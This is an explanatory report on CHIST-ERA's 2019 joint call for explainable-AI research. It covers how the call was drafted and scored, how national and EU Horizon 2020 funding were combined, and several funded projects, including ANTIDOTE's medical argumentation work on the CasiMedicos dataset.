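# CHIST-ERA's 2019 call on explainable machine learning and its Horizon 2020 co-funding

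## What the call asked for and how projects were chosen

CHIST-ERA is a network of national and regional research funding organisations, most of them European, that has run joint calls for research in information and communication technologies (ICT) since 2010. Its Call 2019 opened in December 2019, funded by the participating countries with a contribution from Horizon 2020, the EU's research and innovation programme for 2014 to 2020. One of its two topics was explainable AI (XAI), which means methods meant to let people understand why an AI system produced a given output. The other was computing for environmental sustainability. Most of the published figures combine the two topics.

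Joint calls exist because national agencies mostly fund researchers in their own country. A team spread over France, Poland and Portugal would ordinarily have to apply to three agencies, which could reach different decisions. In a CHIST-ERA call, the team writes one proposal, one international panel ranks it, and each agency funds the partners from its own country or region.

### Ten years of yearly calls

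CHIST-ERA grew from 9 funding organisations in 9 countries in 2009 to 29 in 25 countries ten years later, according to *AI in CHIST-ERA Call 2019*, slides by the network's coordinator, Girerd (2019), for an audience in Budapest. *ERA-Net CHIST-ERA* (2010), a notice from the French National Research Agency (ANR), which coordinates the network, gives the starting figure as ten agencies and ministries. The first call, in September 2010, covered quantum information and "the Challenge of Consciousness" in computing systems. Later topics were often more practical, such as low-power computing, robots that recognise and handle objects, and data processing for factories. By Call 2018 the network had chosen 79 projects under 18 topics, according to the Research Council of Lithuania, one of its members, and a typical project had three to five partners and cost €0.8 million to €1 million.

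Successive EU grants have supported the network. CHIST-ERA I, II and III ran until November 2019, and CHIST-ERA IV followed in December to manage Calls 2019, 2020 and 2021, according to *European Coordinated Research on Long-term ICT and ICT-based Scientific and Technological Challenges* in CORDIS, the EU's research database.

Each year, the funders collect candidate topics and pick two at a workshop with their scientific advisory board. They then hold a conference, open to any researcher interested in those topics, where participants help define what the call should ask for and look for partners. The call follows, then the evaluation. Once projects are running, their members meet at a yearly seminar. The funders aim to publish each call less than twelve months after choosing its topics because ICT research moves quickly, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*.

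The conference for Call 2019 took place in Tallinn on 11–13 June 2019. CHIST-ERA had circulated a one-paragraph draft of each topic beforehand. A pre-announcement was out by 29 October, when the Polish National Science Centre (NCN, 2019) pointed its researchers to it. The call opened on 2 December.

### The black-box problem

In machine learning, a program derives its own rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The most successful kind, the deep neural network, does this by adjusting a very large set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Those numbers do not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. CHIST-ERA's *Call 2019 Draft Topics* (2019), circulated before Tallinn, uses the common name for such systems, "black boxes", and adds that in most cases even the researchers cannot explain how and why a system arrived at a prediction. ECML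 PKDD's *Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written by the organisers of a research workshop that September, describes automated decision systems as typically "completely obscure" and lists legal, ethical and practical worries that follow.

A made-up loan decision shows the main ways of responding. A bank trains a neural network on its past loans. A new applicant earns €20,000 a year, missed three payments last year and moved house six months ago. The network estimates her chance of default at 70%. The bank refuses the loan, and she asks why.

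The bank could produce a post-hoc explanation, which probes the trained network from outside without changing it. A common form is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In the crudest version, the bank changes one fact at a time and reruns the network. The risk drops from 70% to 30% with no missed payments, to 60% with a typical income, and to 68% with a longer stay at one address. The scores are therefore 40, 10 and 2 percentage points, and the applicant learns that the missed payments raised the risk the most. This method is useful and works on almost any model, but the scores only describe how the output changes when the input changes. They also depend on the bank's choices, such as what counts as a typical income, and their sum may not be meaningful when the facts interact.

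Alternatively, the bank could have built a model that people can follow from the start. Such a model might give two points for each missed payment and one for an income below €25,000, and refuse anyone with five or more. The applicant has seven points. With only one missed payment, she would have had three and received the loan. The calculation is itself the explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent it, though a rule this simple may predict defaults less well than the network does.

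Neither approach reveals faults in the underlying data. If the bank's city branches recorded missed payments carefully and its rural branches did not, city customers will look riskier than they are. An attribution score would correctly show that missed payments drove the decision, and the points rule would show its arithmetic, but somebody would still have to examine how the bank gathered the data to find the faulty records.

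### The topic text

In the full announcement, *Call 2019 for Research Proposals* (2019), CHIST-ERA's funders set the objective of making "machine learning-based AI explainable". They expected that explanation would have to be part of a system's design from the start, including data collection and the training of algorithms. One of the outcomes they wanted was explainability that helps to find and remove biases in the data.

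The call did not rule out post-hoc work. Its list of outcomes covers "new and existing AI systems", and its expected impacts include methods for adding explainability to current ones. A project that built better attribution scores for networks already in use was eligible, even if the call's opening paragraphs favoured other approaches. This made the topic very broad. Applicants could propose algorithms, user interfaces, frameworks for what the funders called "Explainability by Design", or use cases in a single field.

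CHIST-ERA also asked applicants to consider what level of explanation is required or appropriate for whom, which it treated as a legal and ethical matter as well as a design problem. People need different levels of explanation depending on their stake in a system and their technical knowledge. Someone whose application a bank has refused wants to know what she could change. An engineer at the bank wants to know whether the network is relying on a bad record. A regulator may care little about either question and want to see the pattern over ten thousand decisions.

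The call text mentions law mainly as a prediction. The funders thought a "right to an explanation" for decisions that affect an individual was likely in future, and they used this as a reason for doing the research now. They named no statute, gave no date and set no legal standard for projects to meet.

The most demanding request was for ways to measure whether explanations work. CHIST-ERA wanted objective benchmarks and evaluation strategies, at both the human and the technical level, and suggested evaluating how far an explanation enhances transparency, trust and usability. It left applicants to work out how to handle the difficulties of measuring these. One contributor to Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Issues in Explainable AI* (2019), a collection of talk abstracts from that October, pointed to evidence that people sometimes overestimate how much they have understood from an explanation,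 so asking them is unreliable. Researchers can observe behaviour instead, for instance by checking whether people correctly predict the system's next decision, but then they have to decide which tasks count as understanding. Trust is also an awkward measure, because a good explanation of a wrong decision ought to lower trust, while a fluent one may well raise it.

They also encouraged applicants to design projects with end users, policy makers and industry, and to involve young researchers, small high-tech companies and partners from the "Widening Countries", where participation in EU research programmes is lower. In this call, those countries were Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Turkey. Successful applicants had to deposit their publications in an open archive and supply a data management plan with each yearly report.

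Little of this was in the draft. Before Tallinn, CHIST-ERA had framed the topic as a problem with algorithms. It argued that deep networks turn data into representations people cannot read, that users therefore cannot understand or trust the results, and that research should give users detailed information about why a system reached a decision. The draft did not cover data collection, bias, ethics, audiences with different needs, how to measure explanations or a right to an explanation. The final version no longer named deep neural networks, and it dropped the aim of reducing vulnerability and a list of application sectors that included healthcare, machine translation and autonomous vehicles. It is about whole systems and the people around them, and social scientists and lawyers could find a place in it much more easily.

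It is harder to determine how much of the change came from the conference, because CHIST-ERA credited the Tallinn consultation as a whole with forming the scope of the call and did not trace particular changes to particular discussions. Girerd was still presenting the draft wording on 2 July, three weeks after the conference. CHIST-ERA published the final wording by the autumn in its *Pre-announcement of Call 2019* (2019), so applicants had it for about three and a half months before the first deadline.

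### Who could apply

A consortium needed at least three independent partners, each requesting money from a participating funding organisation, in at least three countries. Two of those countries, not counting the United Kingdom, had to be EU member states or associated with the EU programme. A team from Québec, the UK and one other country was therefore ineligible.

Twenty-eight funding organisations from 25 countries (counting Canada, through Québec) took part in the XAI topic. None were from Germany or the Netherlands. Researchers there could still join a project, but only with their own money, and they did not count towards the minimum of three.

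Funding limits prevented one strong group from applying with two token partners. Partners from any one country could request at most 60% of the total, and any single partner at most 40%. In a team of three from three countries, only the 40% limit mattered, and it guaranteed the smallest partner at least a fifth of the money. The 60% limit mattered when one country had several partners. Two French laboratories, for example, could ask for 30% each, but not 35%. The 40% limit seems to have been added late, since in July Girerd listed only a 60% limit, which applied to each funding organisation instead of each country.

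Every partner had to meet its own funder's rules as well as the common ones. The Israeli funder required an industrial partner, while the Finnish, Spanish and British funders would not pay for industrial partners. Some agencies wanted applicants to contact them beforehand, and some wanted extra forms. NCN, for example, told Polish teams to file a separate national application within seven days of the full proposal. CHIST-ERA warned applicants to remove any doubt about a partner's eligibility, because one ineligible partner could put the whole consortium at risk.

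### From short proposal to funding

Selection ran in two stages. Each consortium submitted a short proposal of at most ten pages by 14 February 2020. The secretariat and the national funders checked eligibility, and a panel of experts for each topic then scored and ranked the proposals. A steering committee of the funders' representatives invited the best-ranked teams to submit a full proposal of 25 to 35 pages by 2 July, taking enough teams that their funding requests totalled about three times the available budget. Each panel scored the full proposals, this time with the help of outside reviewers. Applicants received a report on the panel's assessment at each stage.

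The XAI panel had 22 members, according to ANR's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019 Edition 2020 Comité d’évaluation scientifique* (2020). Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington chaired it, with Brigitte Krenn of the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence as deputy. Most of the others were academics at European universities, and three worked for companies: Apple, Orange and O2 Czech Republic.

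The panel gave marks out of five on these criteria:

| Criterion | Minimum mark | Weight | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the topic | 4 | 1 | Short proposals only |
| Scientific and technological quality | 3.5 | 2 | Both |
| Impact | 3.5 | 2 | Both |
| Implementation | 3 | 1 | Both |

Quality included the soundness of the idea, the reproducibility of the results and, unusually, the "high risk of the research proposed". CHIST-ERA wanted projects that might fail, provided the method was plausible and flexible enough to cope with the risk. Impact covered the effects listed in the topic text, so the panel could credit a consortium for including a partner from a Widening Country or a small company. Implementation covered the work plan, management, use of resources and fit between partners.

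A short proposal could have a high weighted total and still fail by missing a minimum mark. One with 5 for relevance, quality and impact but 2.5 for implementation would total 5 + 10 + 10 + 2.5, or 27.5 out of 30, and be rejected because the minimum for implementation was 3. One with 4 for relevance, 4 for quality, 3.5 for impact and 3 for implementation would total only 4 + 8 + 7 + 3, or 22, but stay in the competition. It would still have to rank high enough to be invited.

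At the second stage relevance dropped out, and quality and impact together rose from two thirds of the total weight to four fifths.

The steering committee decided which projects to recommend based on the panel's ranking and the money available, which was held in separate national budgets. Estonia's agency was the most constrained and expected to support one project across both topics. If proposals were tied, the committee would prefer the combination that used the most money, which favoured projects with partners from countries where demand was lower. It would also try to let every funder support at least one project, and would give priority to projects with partners from Widening Countries. Each funder then made its own agreement with its own researchers.

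### How many succeeded

The two topics together drew 162 short proposals and 79 full ones, according to *CHIST-ERA Call 2019*, an entry in ERA-LEARN's database of European joint research calls. About half the teams therefore reached the second stage, more than the rule implied. Three times the indicative budget of €16 million is €48 million, enough for 48 to 60 projects of the usual size. Either the committee invited more teams than planned or the teams asked for less than usual.

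NCN (2020) reported 17 selected projects on 26 November 2020, but ERA-LEARN lists 18 funded ones, and neither explains the difference. The list was not quite final in November. ANR's *CHIST-ERA Call 2019* (2021) shows that the French agency was still running administrative and financial checks on its partners in February 2021, but such checks are more likely to remove a project than to add one.

Call 2019 funded 17 or 18 projects, which was 10% or 11% of short proposals. Girerd had put the average success rate for earlier calls at 18%, which would have meant 29 projects in Call 2019. He did not specify whether he was counting short or full proposals for two-stage calls, and the Call 2019 rate rises to 22% or 23% if only the 79 full proposals are counted. Measured from the first submission, Call 2019 was more competitive than usual because it drew more proposals. The network funded more projects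 than its typical 10 to 15 a year, but the number of proposals grew faster. According to CORDIS, earlier calls had attracted about 50 proposals each, and this one attracted more than three times as many. The next call, on brain-computer interfaces and sustainable ICT, drew 53 proposals in a single stage and led to 10 projects, a rate of 19%, according to ERA-LEARN's *CHIST-ERA Call 2020*.

ERA-LEARN and NCN both give application totals for the call's two topics combined, so those totals don't show how many applications were about explainable AI (XAI) or what share of them succeeded. ANR lists nine selected projects with French partners, eight of which have titles about explanation in AI. NCN's list of projects with Polish teams adds one more, so at least nine of the 17 or 18 selected projects were on XAI.

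## How national and EU money were combined, and how this differed from direct EU grants

The 28 funding organisations in Call 2019 paid their own researchers instead of using a central fund. The EU then reimbursed part of this spending through an ERA-NET Cofund, a type of Horizon 2020 grant that goes to a group of research funders rather than to researchers.

### What each country offered

The indicative budget for both topics was about €16 million. The individual commitments that CHIST-ERA published add up to slightly more, €16.78 million, and France's was twenty times the size of Estonia's. These are some of them:

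| Funder | Budget | Projects expected | Limit on requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €2 million | 8–10 | €350,000 per project |
| Finland | €1 million | 2–4 | €450,000 per partner |
| United Kingdom | €1 million | 3 | €350,000 per project |
| Québec | €780,000 | 4 | €65,000 per year |
| Poland | €500,000 | 2 | None |
| Portugal | €300,000 | 3 | €100,000 per project |
| Ireland | €150,000 | 1 | Set by type of staff |
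| Estonia | €100,000 | 1 | €100,000 per project |

The caps were a poor guide to how much a partner could expect. If France supported ten projects, each would get €200,000 on average, well below the cap. Ireland's whole budget was less than the €160,000 that its funder allowed for one postdoctoral researcher over a full project.

The call set no fixed split of funding between its topics. Four funders (one of Austria's two, Italy's nuclear physics institute, the Swedish Research Council and the UK funder) supported only XAI, with €2.12 million between them. The other 24 would support either topic, so the amount available for XAI depended largely on which projects the panels ranked highest.

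The funders also wanted different kinds of research. The Czech agency accepted only applied work with a usable result, such as a patent, prototype or software, while the Polish agency accepted only basic research with no direct commercial use. Czech and Polish teams could still join the same project, but they would have to describe their parts very differently. Slovakia funded only institutes of its Academy of Sciences, so a Slovak university had to bring its own money and could not coordinate a project.

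Some funders covered only part of a team's costs. Finland paid up to 70% and the UK 80%. Italy's research ministry paid a university 70% of its costs for basic research and 50% for industrial research.

### What the EU reimbursed

The EU money came from Future and Emerging Technologies (FET), the part of Horizon 2020 for long-term, high-risk research. The European Commission's *Horizon 2020* work programme for 2018–2020 set aside €6 million for an ERA-NET Cofund in this area and allowed at most one grant. The winning network had to run one joint call with EU co-funding and could then run others without it. Brandenburg and Bodisch (2018), in *ERA-NET COFUND in practice*, call the compulsory one the "cofunded call".

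Call 2019 was the cofunded call of CHIST-ERA IV. The project plan published by TACR, the Czech technology agency, lists it in separate work packages from Calls 2020 and 2021. The EU therefore helped pay for the research in Call 2019, but helped only with the cost of running the later calls.

According to ERA-LEARN, a funder's eligible costs are the money it gives to projects in the cofunded call, a lump sum of €29,000 a year if it takes part in the network's other activities, and an extra 25% of that lump sum for overheads. The EU pays at most 33% of the total.

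Under the previous grant, CHIST-ERA III, for example, the Czech agency TACR committed €1 million to projects. Other activities at €29,000 a year for five years come to €145,000, or €181,250 with overheads, which brings the eligible costs to €1,181,250. The EU's 33% share is then €389,812.50, which matches the maximum contribution that TACR lists for itself.

CHIST-ERA IV requested €6 million from the EU, or 29.7% of its estimated cost of €20,229,477, according to TACR. At 33% it could have requested about €6.68 million, but it probably asked for less because the Commission had budgeted only €6 million. These are planning figures. ERA-LEARN (2015), summarising the experience of early Cofund networks, describes the EU limit as a share of real expenditure, so the final payment also depended on what the agencies spent. The €20.2 million includes several years of coordination as well as research.

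### One country's share of a project

Portugal's Foundation for Science and Technology (FCT) publishes the total budgets of the projects it supported alongside its own grants:

| Project | Topic | Total budget | Portuguese grant | Portuguese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIDOTE | XAI | €957,478 | €87,021 | 9% |
| CIMPLE | XAI | €1,080,590 | €90,000 | 8% |
| XAIface | XAI | €761,410 | €89,753 | 12% |
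| XPM | XAI | €604,236 | €89,885 | 15% |
| SEEDS | Environment | €500,429 | €89,325 | 18% |
| 4Map4Health | Environment | €958,509 | €89,281 | 9% |

ANTIDOTE, a project on explainable AI for medicine, had partners in five countries. Portugal's funding agency, FCT, paid €87,021, and the other €870,457 had to come from Belgium, France, Italy and Spain. EU money does not appear as a separate item because it went to the funding agencies. If the EU reimbursed FCT for 29.7% of its grant, about €26,000 of the Portuguese share came from the EU.

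The Portuguese grants were almost identical, even though the largest project had more than twice the budget of the smallest. Each was worth about €30,000 a year over three years. The Irish funder allowed up to €93,000 for one PhD student over a whole project. A Portuguese team could do useful work with its grant, but only as a small part of a larger effort or with other money.

### When one funder runs out

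Separate national budgets can prevent a good project from being funded even when the call as a whole has enough money. Suppose the panel ranks two projects first and second, and each has an Estonian partner asking for €100,000. Funding the first uses up Estonia's budget. The second cannot go ahead as planned, even though France and Finland may have money left, and a project ranked tenth with no Estonian partner may be funded instead. Dropping the Estonian team might not help, because a consortium with partners in only three countries would no longer meet the minimum number of countries.

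A national eligibility rule can have the same effect. The Swedish Research Council required a parallel application by 14:00 on 30 June 2020, two days before the joint deadline for full proposals. A Swedish team that missed the Council's deadline became ineligible, and its partners in other countries could lose their project too.

ERA-LEARN lists several remedies that Cofund networks had tried by 2015: setting adequate national budgets from the start, limiting how many proposals an applicant could join, raising a budget after the first stage, and limiting full proposals to between 2 and 3.5 times what each national budget could support. CHIST-ERA's limit was about three times the total budget, which did less to protect small funders from too many requests. But Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland each allowed a lead researcher only one proposal. In rare cases CHIST-ERA could also ask a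 partner to apply to a different funder, which would mainly help in countries with two funders, such as Austria, Belgium and Italy.

The EU contribution can also help, depending on how the network divides it. ERA-LEARN describes three options. In the first, the network raises every national budget by the same proportion, which is predictable but leaves small budgets small. An extra 40% would give Estonia €140,000, still too little for two partners asking for €100,000 each. In the second, the network keeps the whole contribution in a common pot and uses it to fill gaps. This would cover the missing €100,000, but some agencies would receive much more than others, which might lead to objections. The third option combines these approaches. Of the networks that responded to ERA-LEARN, 66% put at least part of the money in a shared pot.

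It is unclear which option CHIST-ERA IV used. Girerd told applicants that there was "no common pot", but he was explaining how partners would receive their grants. The agencies could still have shared the EU reimbursement among themselves.

At least one agency, Portugal's FCT, increased its funding, from the €300,000 it had committed for an expected three projects to €535,265 granted to six. The original budget would have covered only three of the six, and the other three had combined budgets of at least €1.87 million. The extra €235,265 may therefore have allowed research costing several times that amount to go ahead. FCT does not specify whether the increase came from its own funds or from the EU contribution.

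Such an adjustment could not help teams from Germany, the EU's largest economy, or from the Netherlands, because neither country had a funder in the call. The Dutch research council did not take part even though it belonged to CHIST-ERA IV.

### Grants paid directly by the EU

With a direct grant, the EU organises the evaluation and pays the researchers itself. The money comes from one budget, so a team's chances do not depend on how much its own country has left. In collaborative research projects, Horizon 2020 normally covered all of a university's eligible costs, with a flat rate for overheads. A Finnish team in Call 2019 had to cover at least 30% of its costs from other sources.

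The EU was already asking for explainability in its direct calls, so co-funding did not fill a gap in what it was willing to support. A 2019 call in CORDIS's *FET Proactive* entry included a sub-topic on "Human-Centric AI", which described machine learning algorithms as opaque and possibly biased. The Commission wanted "transparency (explainable performance)" and suggested making explanation part of the decision process, so that people could challenge and refine decisions, for example through dialogue with the system. This is very close to CHIST-ERA's request for explanation to be part of a system from the outset. Both calls also asked for new approaches to data collection or ways to deal with bias.

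The main difference was project size. The Commission considered direct grants of up to €4 million over up to four years appropriate for Human-Centric AI projects, although applicants could request other amounts. CHIST-ERA projects lasted two or three years, and the four XAI projects with Portuguese partners had budgets averaging €851,000.

CHIST-ERA used selection criteria similar to those for the European Commission's FET Proactive research grants but weighted them differently. Its preference for high-risk research with a plausible and flexible method came almost word for word from the Commission's criteria. Scientific excellence counted for 60% of the mark and impact for 20% in FET Proactive, but each counted for 40% in the final stage of Call 2019. A project with a modest scientific idea but clear benefits for users, or a strong partner from a Widening Country, would therefore have had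 a better chance with CHIST-ERA.

Other direct grants for explainable AI took different forms. The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists and their teams, supported a project called XAI (grant 834756). NL4XAI (860621) was a doctoral training network, so its grant went towards employing and training PhD students at several institutions. XMANAI brought companies and research groups together to work on explainable AI for manufacturing. None of these three projects had to wait for several national agencies to agree to fund it. ANTIDOTE's partners, by contrast, were in five countries and needed separate grant agreements with their own funders, as well as a consortium agreement with each other. They reported to CHIST-ERA every year, and some funders, such as Italy's ministry, wanted separate reports.

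### What co-funding added

One argument for co-funding is that it adds national money to the EU's. On the estimated figures for CHIST-ERA IV, the national agencies would cover about €2.40 of costs for every euro from the EU. The EU's €6 million would have paid for one and a half direct grants of €4 million. Through CHIST-ERA, it contributed to 17 or 18 projects across the two topics, although it covered only a minority of their cost.

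There is also some evidence that EU money attracted more funders. According to Girerd, the two topics in the 2016 call had 10 funders each. The numbers rose to 18 and 17 in 2017, then fell to 14 and 15 in 2018. He expected 23 and 22 in 2019, and the final numbers were 28 and 24. The 2017 and 2019 calls, which had the most funders, were the two with EU co-funding (Call 2017 was the cofunded call of CHIST-ERA III). Two calls are not many, and the network was growing anyway, but growth alone does not easily explain the fall in 2018.

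Widening Countries had a more secure place in this call than in a direct EU call. Their funders committed €4.62 million, or 28% of the total, and could spend it only on their own researchers. A direct call reserves no such share, so all the money can go to countries that already do well. Québec's researchers also benefited. Canada was neither an EU member nor associated with Horizon 2020, and its researchers could not generally count on EU funding, but Québec's agency offered enough for four projects.

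Some of the national money might have gone to similar research without CHIST-ERA, which weakens the argument about national money. An agency that puts €1 million into a joint call may have taken it from a national AI programme. The Greek funder's €1 million was not entirely national, because it came from structural funds, which the EU provides for regional development. The agencies also did not need EU co-funding to work together, since they later supported ten projects in Call 2020 without it.

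Project counts and budgets make it fairly clear that co-funding spread money across more countries and smaller projects, but also meant more paperwork and a less predictable outcome for applicants. This probably suited a Portuguese or Latvian group that wanted to work with two or three foreign teams, but co-funding was close to useless for a large project that needed several million euros and a German partner. These figures cannot show whether co-funding produced better research. Testing that would require a comparison group, such as proposals that narrowly missed selection or similar teams with direct grants.

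### Later calls and the European Innovation Council

CHIST-ERA IV's members first planned three calls and an end date of 30 November 2024, but the project lasted longer. The CORDIS record of the grant lists six calls, adding Calls 2022 and 2023 and one labelled ORD. According to ERA-LEARN, Calls 2020, 2021 and 2022 each had a single stage, so applicants no longer wrote a short proposal first.

Under Horizon Europe, which followed Horizon 2020, the EU limited its co-funding of collaboration between member states to its own priorities, according to CORDIS's *Support for policy makers*. Countries could still apply for help with joint calls on subjects of their choice. The EU had also begun moving FET topics to the European Innovation Council (EIC), its body for supporting new technologies. Human-Centric AI was one of the first to move, in a 2019 pilot programme.

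CHIST-ERA now describes itself as part of the EIC's Pathfinder programme, which supports early-stage research. But under the funders' agreement for CHIST-ERA's Call 2025, the older grant, CHIST-ERA IV, still pays for the call's common procedures, while the funders pay for the research.

That call was smaller than Call 2019, with 13 funders and about €7.15 million, though it had one topic instead of two. Germany was still absent, but Taiwan had joined. The topic, "Science in your Own Language", covered machine translation of research papers, data and other scientific material. Applicants had to define their datasets and performance measures in advance, whereas the 2019 call had made only a general request for benchmarks. The translation systems did not have to be explainable.

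Explainability was not a topic in Call 2020 either. CHIST-ERA normally looks for new topics each year, so the omission is little evidence of whether its members thought the problem was solved. The EU itself was still funding work on explainability. In a direct Horizon Europe call for 2024, listed by CORDIS, it asked for AI that could give users a meaningful explanation of how it had reached a conclusion, with only an "acceptable loss in accuracy and efficiency".

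## Projects that tested explanations in medicine, physics, industry and public life

Call 2019 funded twelve XAI projects, according to *Applications of Explainable AI for 6G*, a survey by Wang, Qureshi and colleagues (2021). That is about two thirds of the call's 17 or 18 projects.

| Project | Subject | Coordinator | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANTIDOTE | Arguments for and against medical diagnoses | Elena Cabrio | Belgium, France, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
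| CausalXRL | Causal explanations for systems that learn by trial and error | Aditya Gilra | Austria, France, UK |
| CIMPLE | Online misinformation | Raphaël Troncy | Austria, Czech Republic, France, Portugal, UK |
| COHERENT | Robots that explain their actions | – | Italy, Spain, UK |
| EXPECTATION | Personalised explanations from software agents | – | – |
| GraphNEx | Neural networks that work on graphs of linked items | Andrea Cavallaro | France, Switzerland, UK |
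| INFORM | Neural networks for medical images | Panagiotis Papadimitroulas | France, Greece, Poland |
| iSee | Sharing users' experience of explanations | Belén Díaz Agudo | France, Ireland, Spain, UK |
| MUCCA | The same XAI methods in physics, medicine and neuroscience | – | – |
| SAI | Social explainable AI | – | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, Italy, Poland, UK |
| XAIface | Face recognition | Jean-Luc Dugelay | Austria, France, Portugal, Switzerland |
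| XPM | Predicting machine failures | Sławomir Nowaczyk | France, Poland, Portugal, Sweden |

Most of these details come from lists that ANR, FCT and NCN published of projects with French, Portuguese and Polish partners, respectively. A dash marks a detail missing from those lists. For CIMPLE, ANR lists Switzerland where FCT lists the Czech Republic. The Czech Republic is more likely to be correct, because ANR used two-letter country codes and could easily have written CH instead of CZ.

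COHERENT, a three-year project that began in April 2021, worked on robots that explain what they are doing. Its test task was helping a person fold clothes, according to PRISCA's *COHERENT*, a summary from a partner laboratory in Naples. A robot can fail at this because it locates a sleeve wrongly with its camera, uses a learned movement that doesn't suit thick cloth, or plans the steps in the wrong order. The team wanted to combine information about perception, movement and planning into one explanation, which the robot could give during the task, on request or when something unexpected happened. The person could then change the plan or help with a difficult fold.

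The COHERENT team planned to test the explanations on people, using repeatable tasks and measures of trust and acceptance. A folding task can also test whether people who hear the explanation give the robot better help.

### Arguing for a diagnosis

The ANTIDOTE team had medical students in mind. A student would describe a patient, and the system would propose a diagnosis, argue for it and argue against the alternatives. The student could then ask for clarification. Agerri, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *HiTZ@Antidote*, divided this work between three models:

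- A prediction model chooses a diagnosis, in the form of a code from the International Classification of Diseases.
- An argumentation model selects statements that support or attack a diagnosis, taken from the patient's case or from other medical sources.
- An interaction model turns those statements into an explanation for the student.

For example, one of the project's exam questions, from *CasiMedicos-Arg* by Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues (2024), concerns a three-year-old girl who has had breast development for three months. She has no pubic hair, and an X-ray shows a bone age of three. The correct answer is to check her again every three or four months, rather than order a biopsy or mammogram or give a drug that treats early puberty. The doctor who wrote the explanation argued against the drug because early puberty would have advanced her bone age, and said a biopsy made sense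 only if there were warning signs.

A feature attribution might show that the girl's bone age strongly affected a network's answer. Unlike an argument, it would not explain why a normal bone age counts against early puberty, so the student would still have to work that out.

But a medically sound argument can have nothing to do with how the network chose its answer. Agerri and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had not studied the connection between the argument and the prediction well, and they wanted ANTIDOTE to use the parts of the text that had influenced the prediction in the argument.

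Cabrio and her co-coordinator, Serena Villata, also worked on a system that avoids the problem by not making predictions. *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for correct and incorrect medical diagnoses* (Molinet, Marro and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that starts with a case and a list of diagnoses already marked as correct or incorrect. The program picks out the symptoms and findings, adds verified facts from an ontology (a structured database of medical terms and the links between them), and fills in templates to write the explanation. This suits teaching, where somebody already knows the answers, but it cannot help a doctor who wants to know why a diagnostic network made a mistake.

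### What CasiMedicos contains

ANTIDOTE's researchers needed examples of doctors arguing about diagnoses, so they used doctors' explanations of questions from Spain's entrance exam for specialist medical training. Each question has a short clinical case and several possible answers. The health ministry publishes the questions and answers every year, and volunteer doctors write explanations on a website called CasiMedicos. The researchers collected 622 questions with their explanations, from exams held between 2005 and 2022, and produced English, French and Italian versions.

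About 27% of the explanations cover every possible answer and about 21% deal only with the correct one, according to *MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024). Roughly 5% do not explicitly explain the correct answer. In one, a psychiatry resident calls the question simple, wishes psychiatry exam questions were more thought-provoking, and gives almost no medical reasoning. The volunteers' work did not always get a second review.

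Sviridova and colleagues then marked up the structure of the arguments. They dropped 64 cases. Some had no explanation, and others asked for the wrong treatment or diagnosis, so the doctor argued against the "correct" answer. In the remaining 558 cases, annotators marked 5,021 claims and 2,313 premises. A premise is an observed fact about the patient, such as the girl's bone age. A claim is a conclusion or a piece of general medical knowledge. The annotators also recorded 2,431 links in which one statement supports another and 1,106 in which one attacks another.

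Most of the premises came from the case descriptions. The doctors' explanations contained 3,003 claims but only 470 premises, or about one per explanation. The doctors often wrote something like "all the symptoms fit" without listing the symptoms, presumably because the reader had just seen them. A model trained to imitate these explanations might also leave out the symptoms, which would not help a student who does not yet know which ones matter.

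### Testing models on the explanations

Alonso and colleagues tested whether the doctors' explanations could help language models to pass the exam. They compared four models with and without extra material. The best results without a doctor's help came from Mistral, a fairly small general-purpose model, after they had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 434 CasiMedicos questions. These are its results in English on 125 other questions:

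| Material added to the question | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 68.0% |
| 7 documents found by automatic search | 87 | 69.6% |
| Up to 32 documents found by automatic search | 94 | 75.2% |
| Doctor's explanation of the incorrect options only | 102 | 81.6% |
| Doctor's full explanation, with references to the answer hidden | 110 | 88.0% |
| Doctor's full explanation | 118 | 94.4% |

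The last row is unsurprising, because the explanations usually reveal the answer. The row above it is more informative. GPT-4 had removed phrases such as "this option is false", so Mistral had to use the medical content, but the removal was incomplete. In a question that asked for the false statement about a kidney disease, the edited explanation still described the first two options as true, which left only three to choose from. The 88% is therefore probably too high a measure of what the medical content contributed.

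Automatic search of medical papers, textbooks and Wikipedia helped much less. With up to 32 documents, Mistral answered nine more questions correctly, which was not a statistically significant gain. Across all four fine-tuned models and four languages, average accuracy fell from 57.7% with no documents to 55.4% with seven and 54.4% with up to 32. Search was more useful to some models that had not been fine-tuned. LLaMA-2, for example, answered 18.4% of the Spanish questions correctly on its own, which is worse than guessing among five options. It answered 36.0% correctly with seven documents and 77.6% with the doctor's explanation.

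Much stronger models have since appeared, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison still shows that the doctors' explanations contained information that these models lacked and that automatic search failed to supply. It did not test whether the models could explain anything, because the explanation was part of the input and a program marked each answer by checking the option number.

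Sviridova and colleagues tested whether a model could find the claims and premises in a text, a task closer to explanation. They scored the models with F1, which penalises both missed passages and false finds, on a scale up to 100. Mistral scored 83.3 on the English cases when trained on English alone. Multilingual BERT, an older and smaller model, scored 76.2.

The task was difficult even for people. When two annotators marked the same 100 cases, their agreement on the exact extent of a passage was 0.77 for claims and 0.66 for premises, on a scale from 0 to 1. They agreed much better on individual words (0.92 and 0.89), so most of the disagreement was about where a passage began and ended.

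Training on several languages improved results in languages other than English. Mistral scored 70.6 on French when trained only on English examples, with wide variation between runs, and 82.1 when trained on examples in all four languages. The team did not test whether models could identify which premises supported or attacked which claims, although the annotators had marked those links. A system like ANTIDOTE's would need the links to build an argument.

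People wrote and labelled the explanations, but in both experiments the researchers scored the models only with automatic measures. ANTIDOTE had planned for medical students to assess the system's arguments for relevance, acceptability and sufficient reasons, and for how well they answered doubts and objections. In 2024, Sviridova and colleagues still described evaluating generated medical explanations as a crucial unsolved problem.

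### The same methods on very different data

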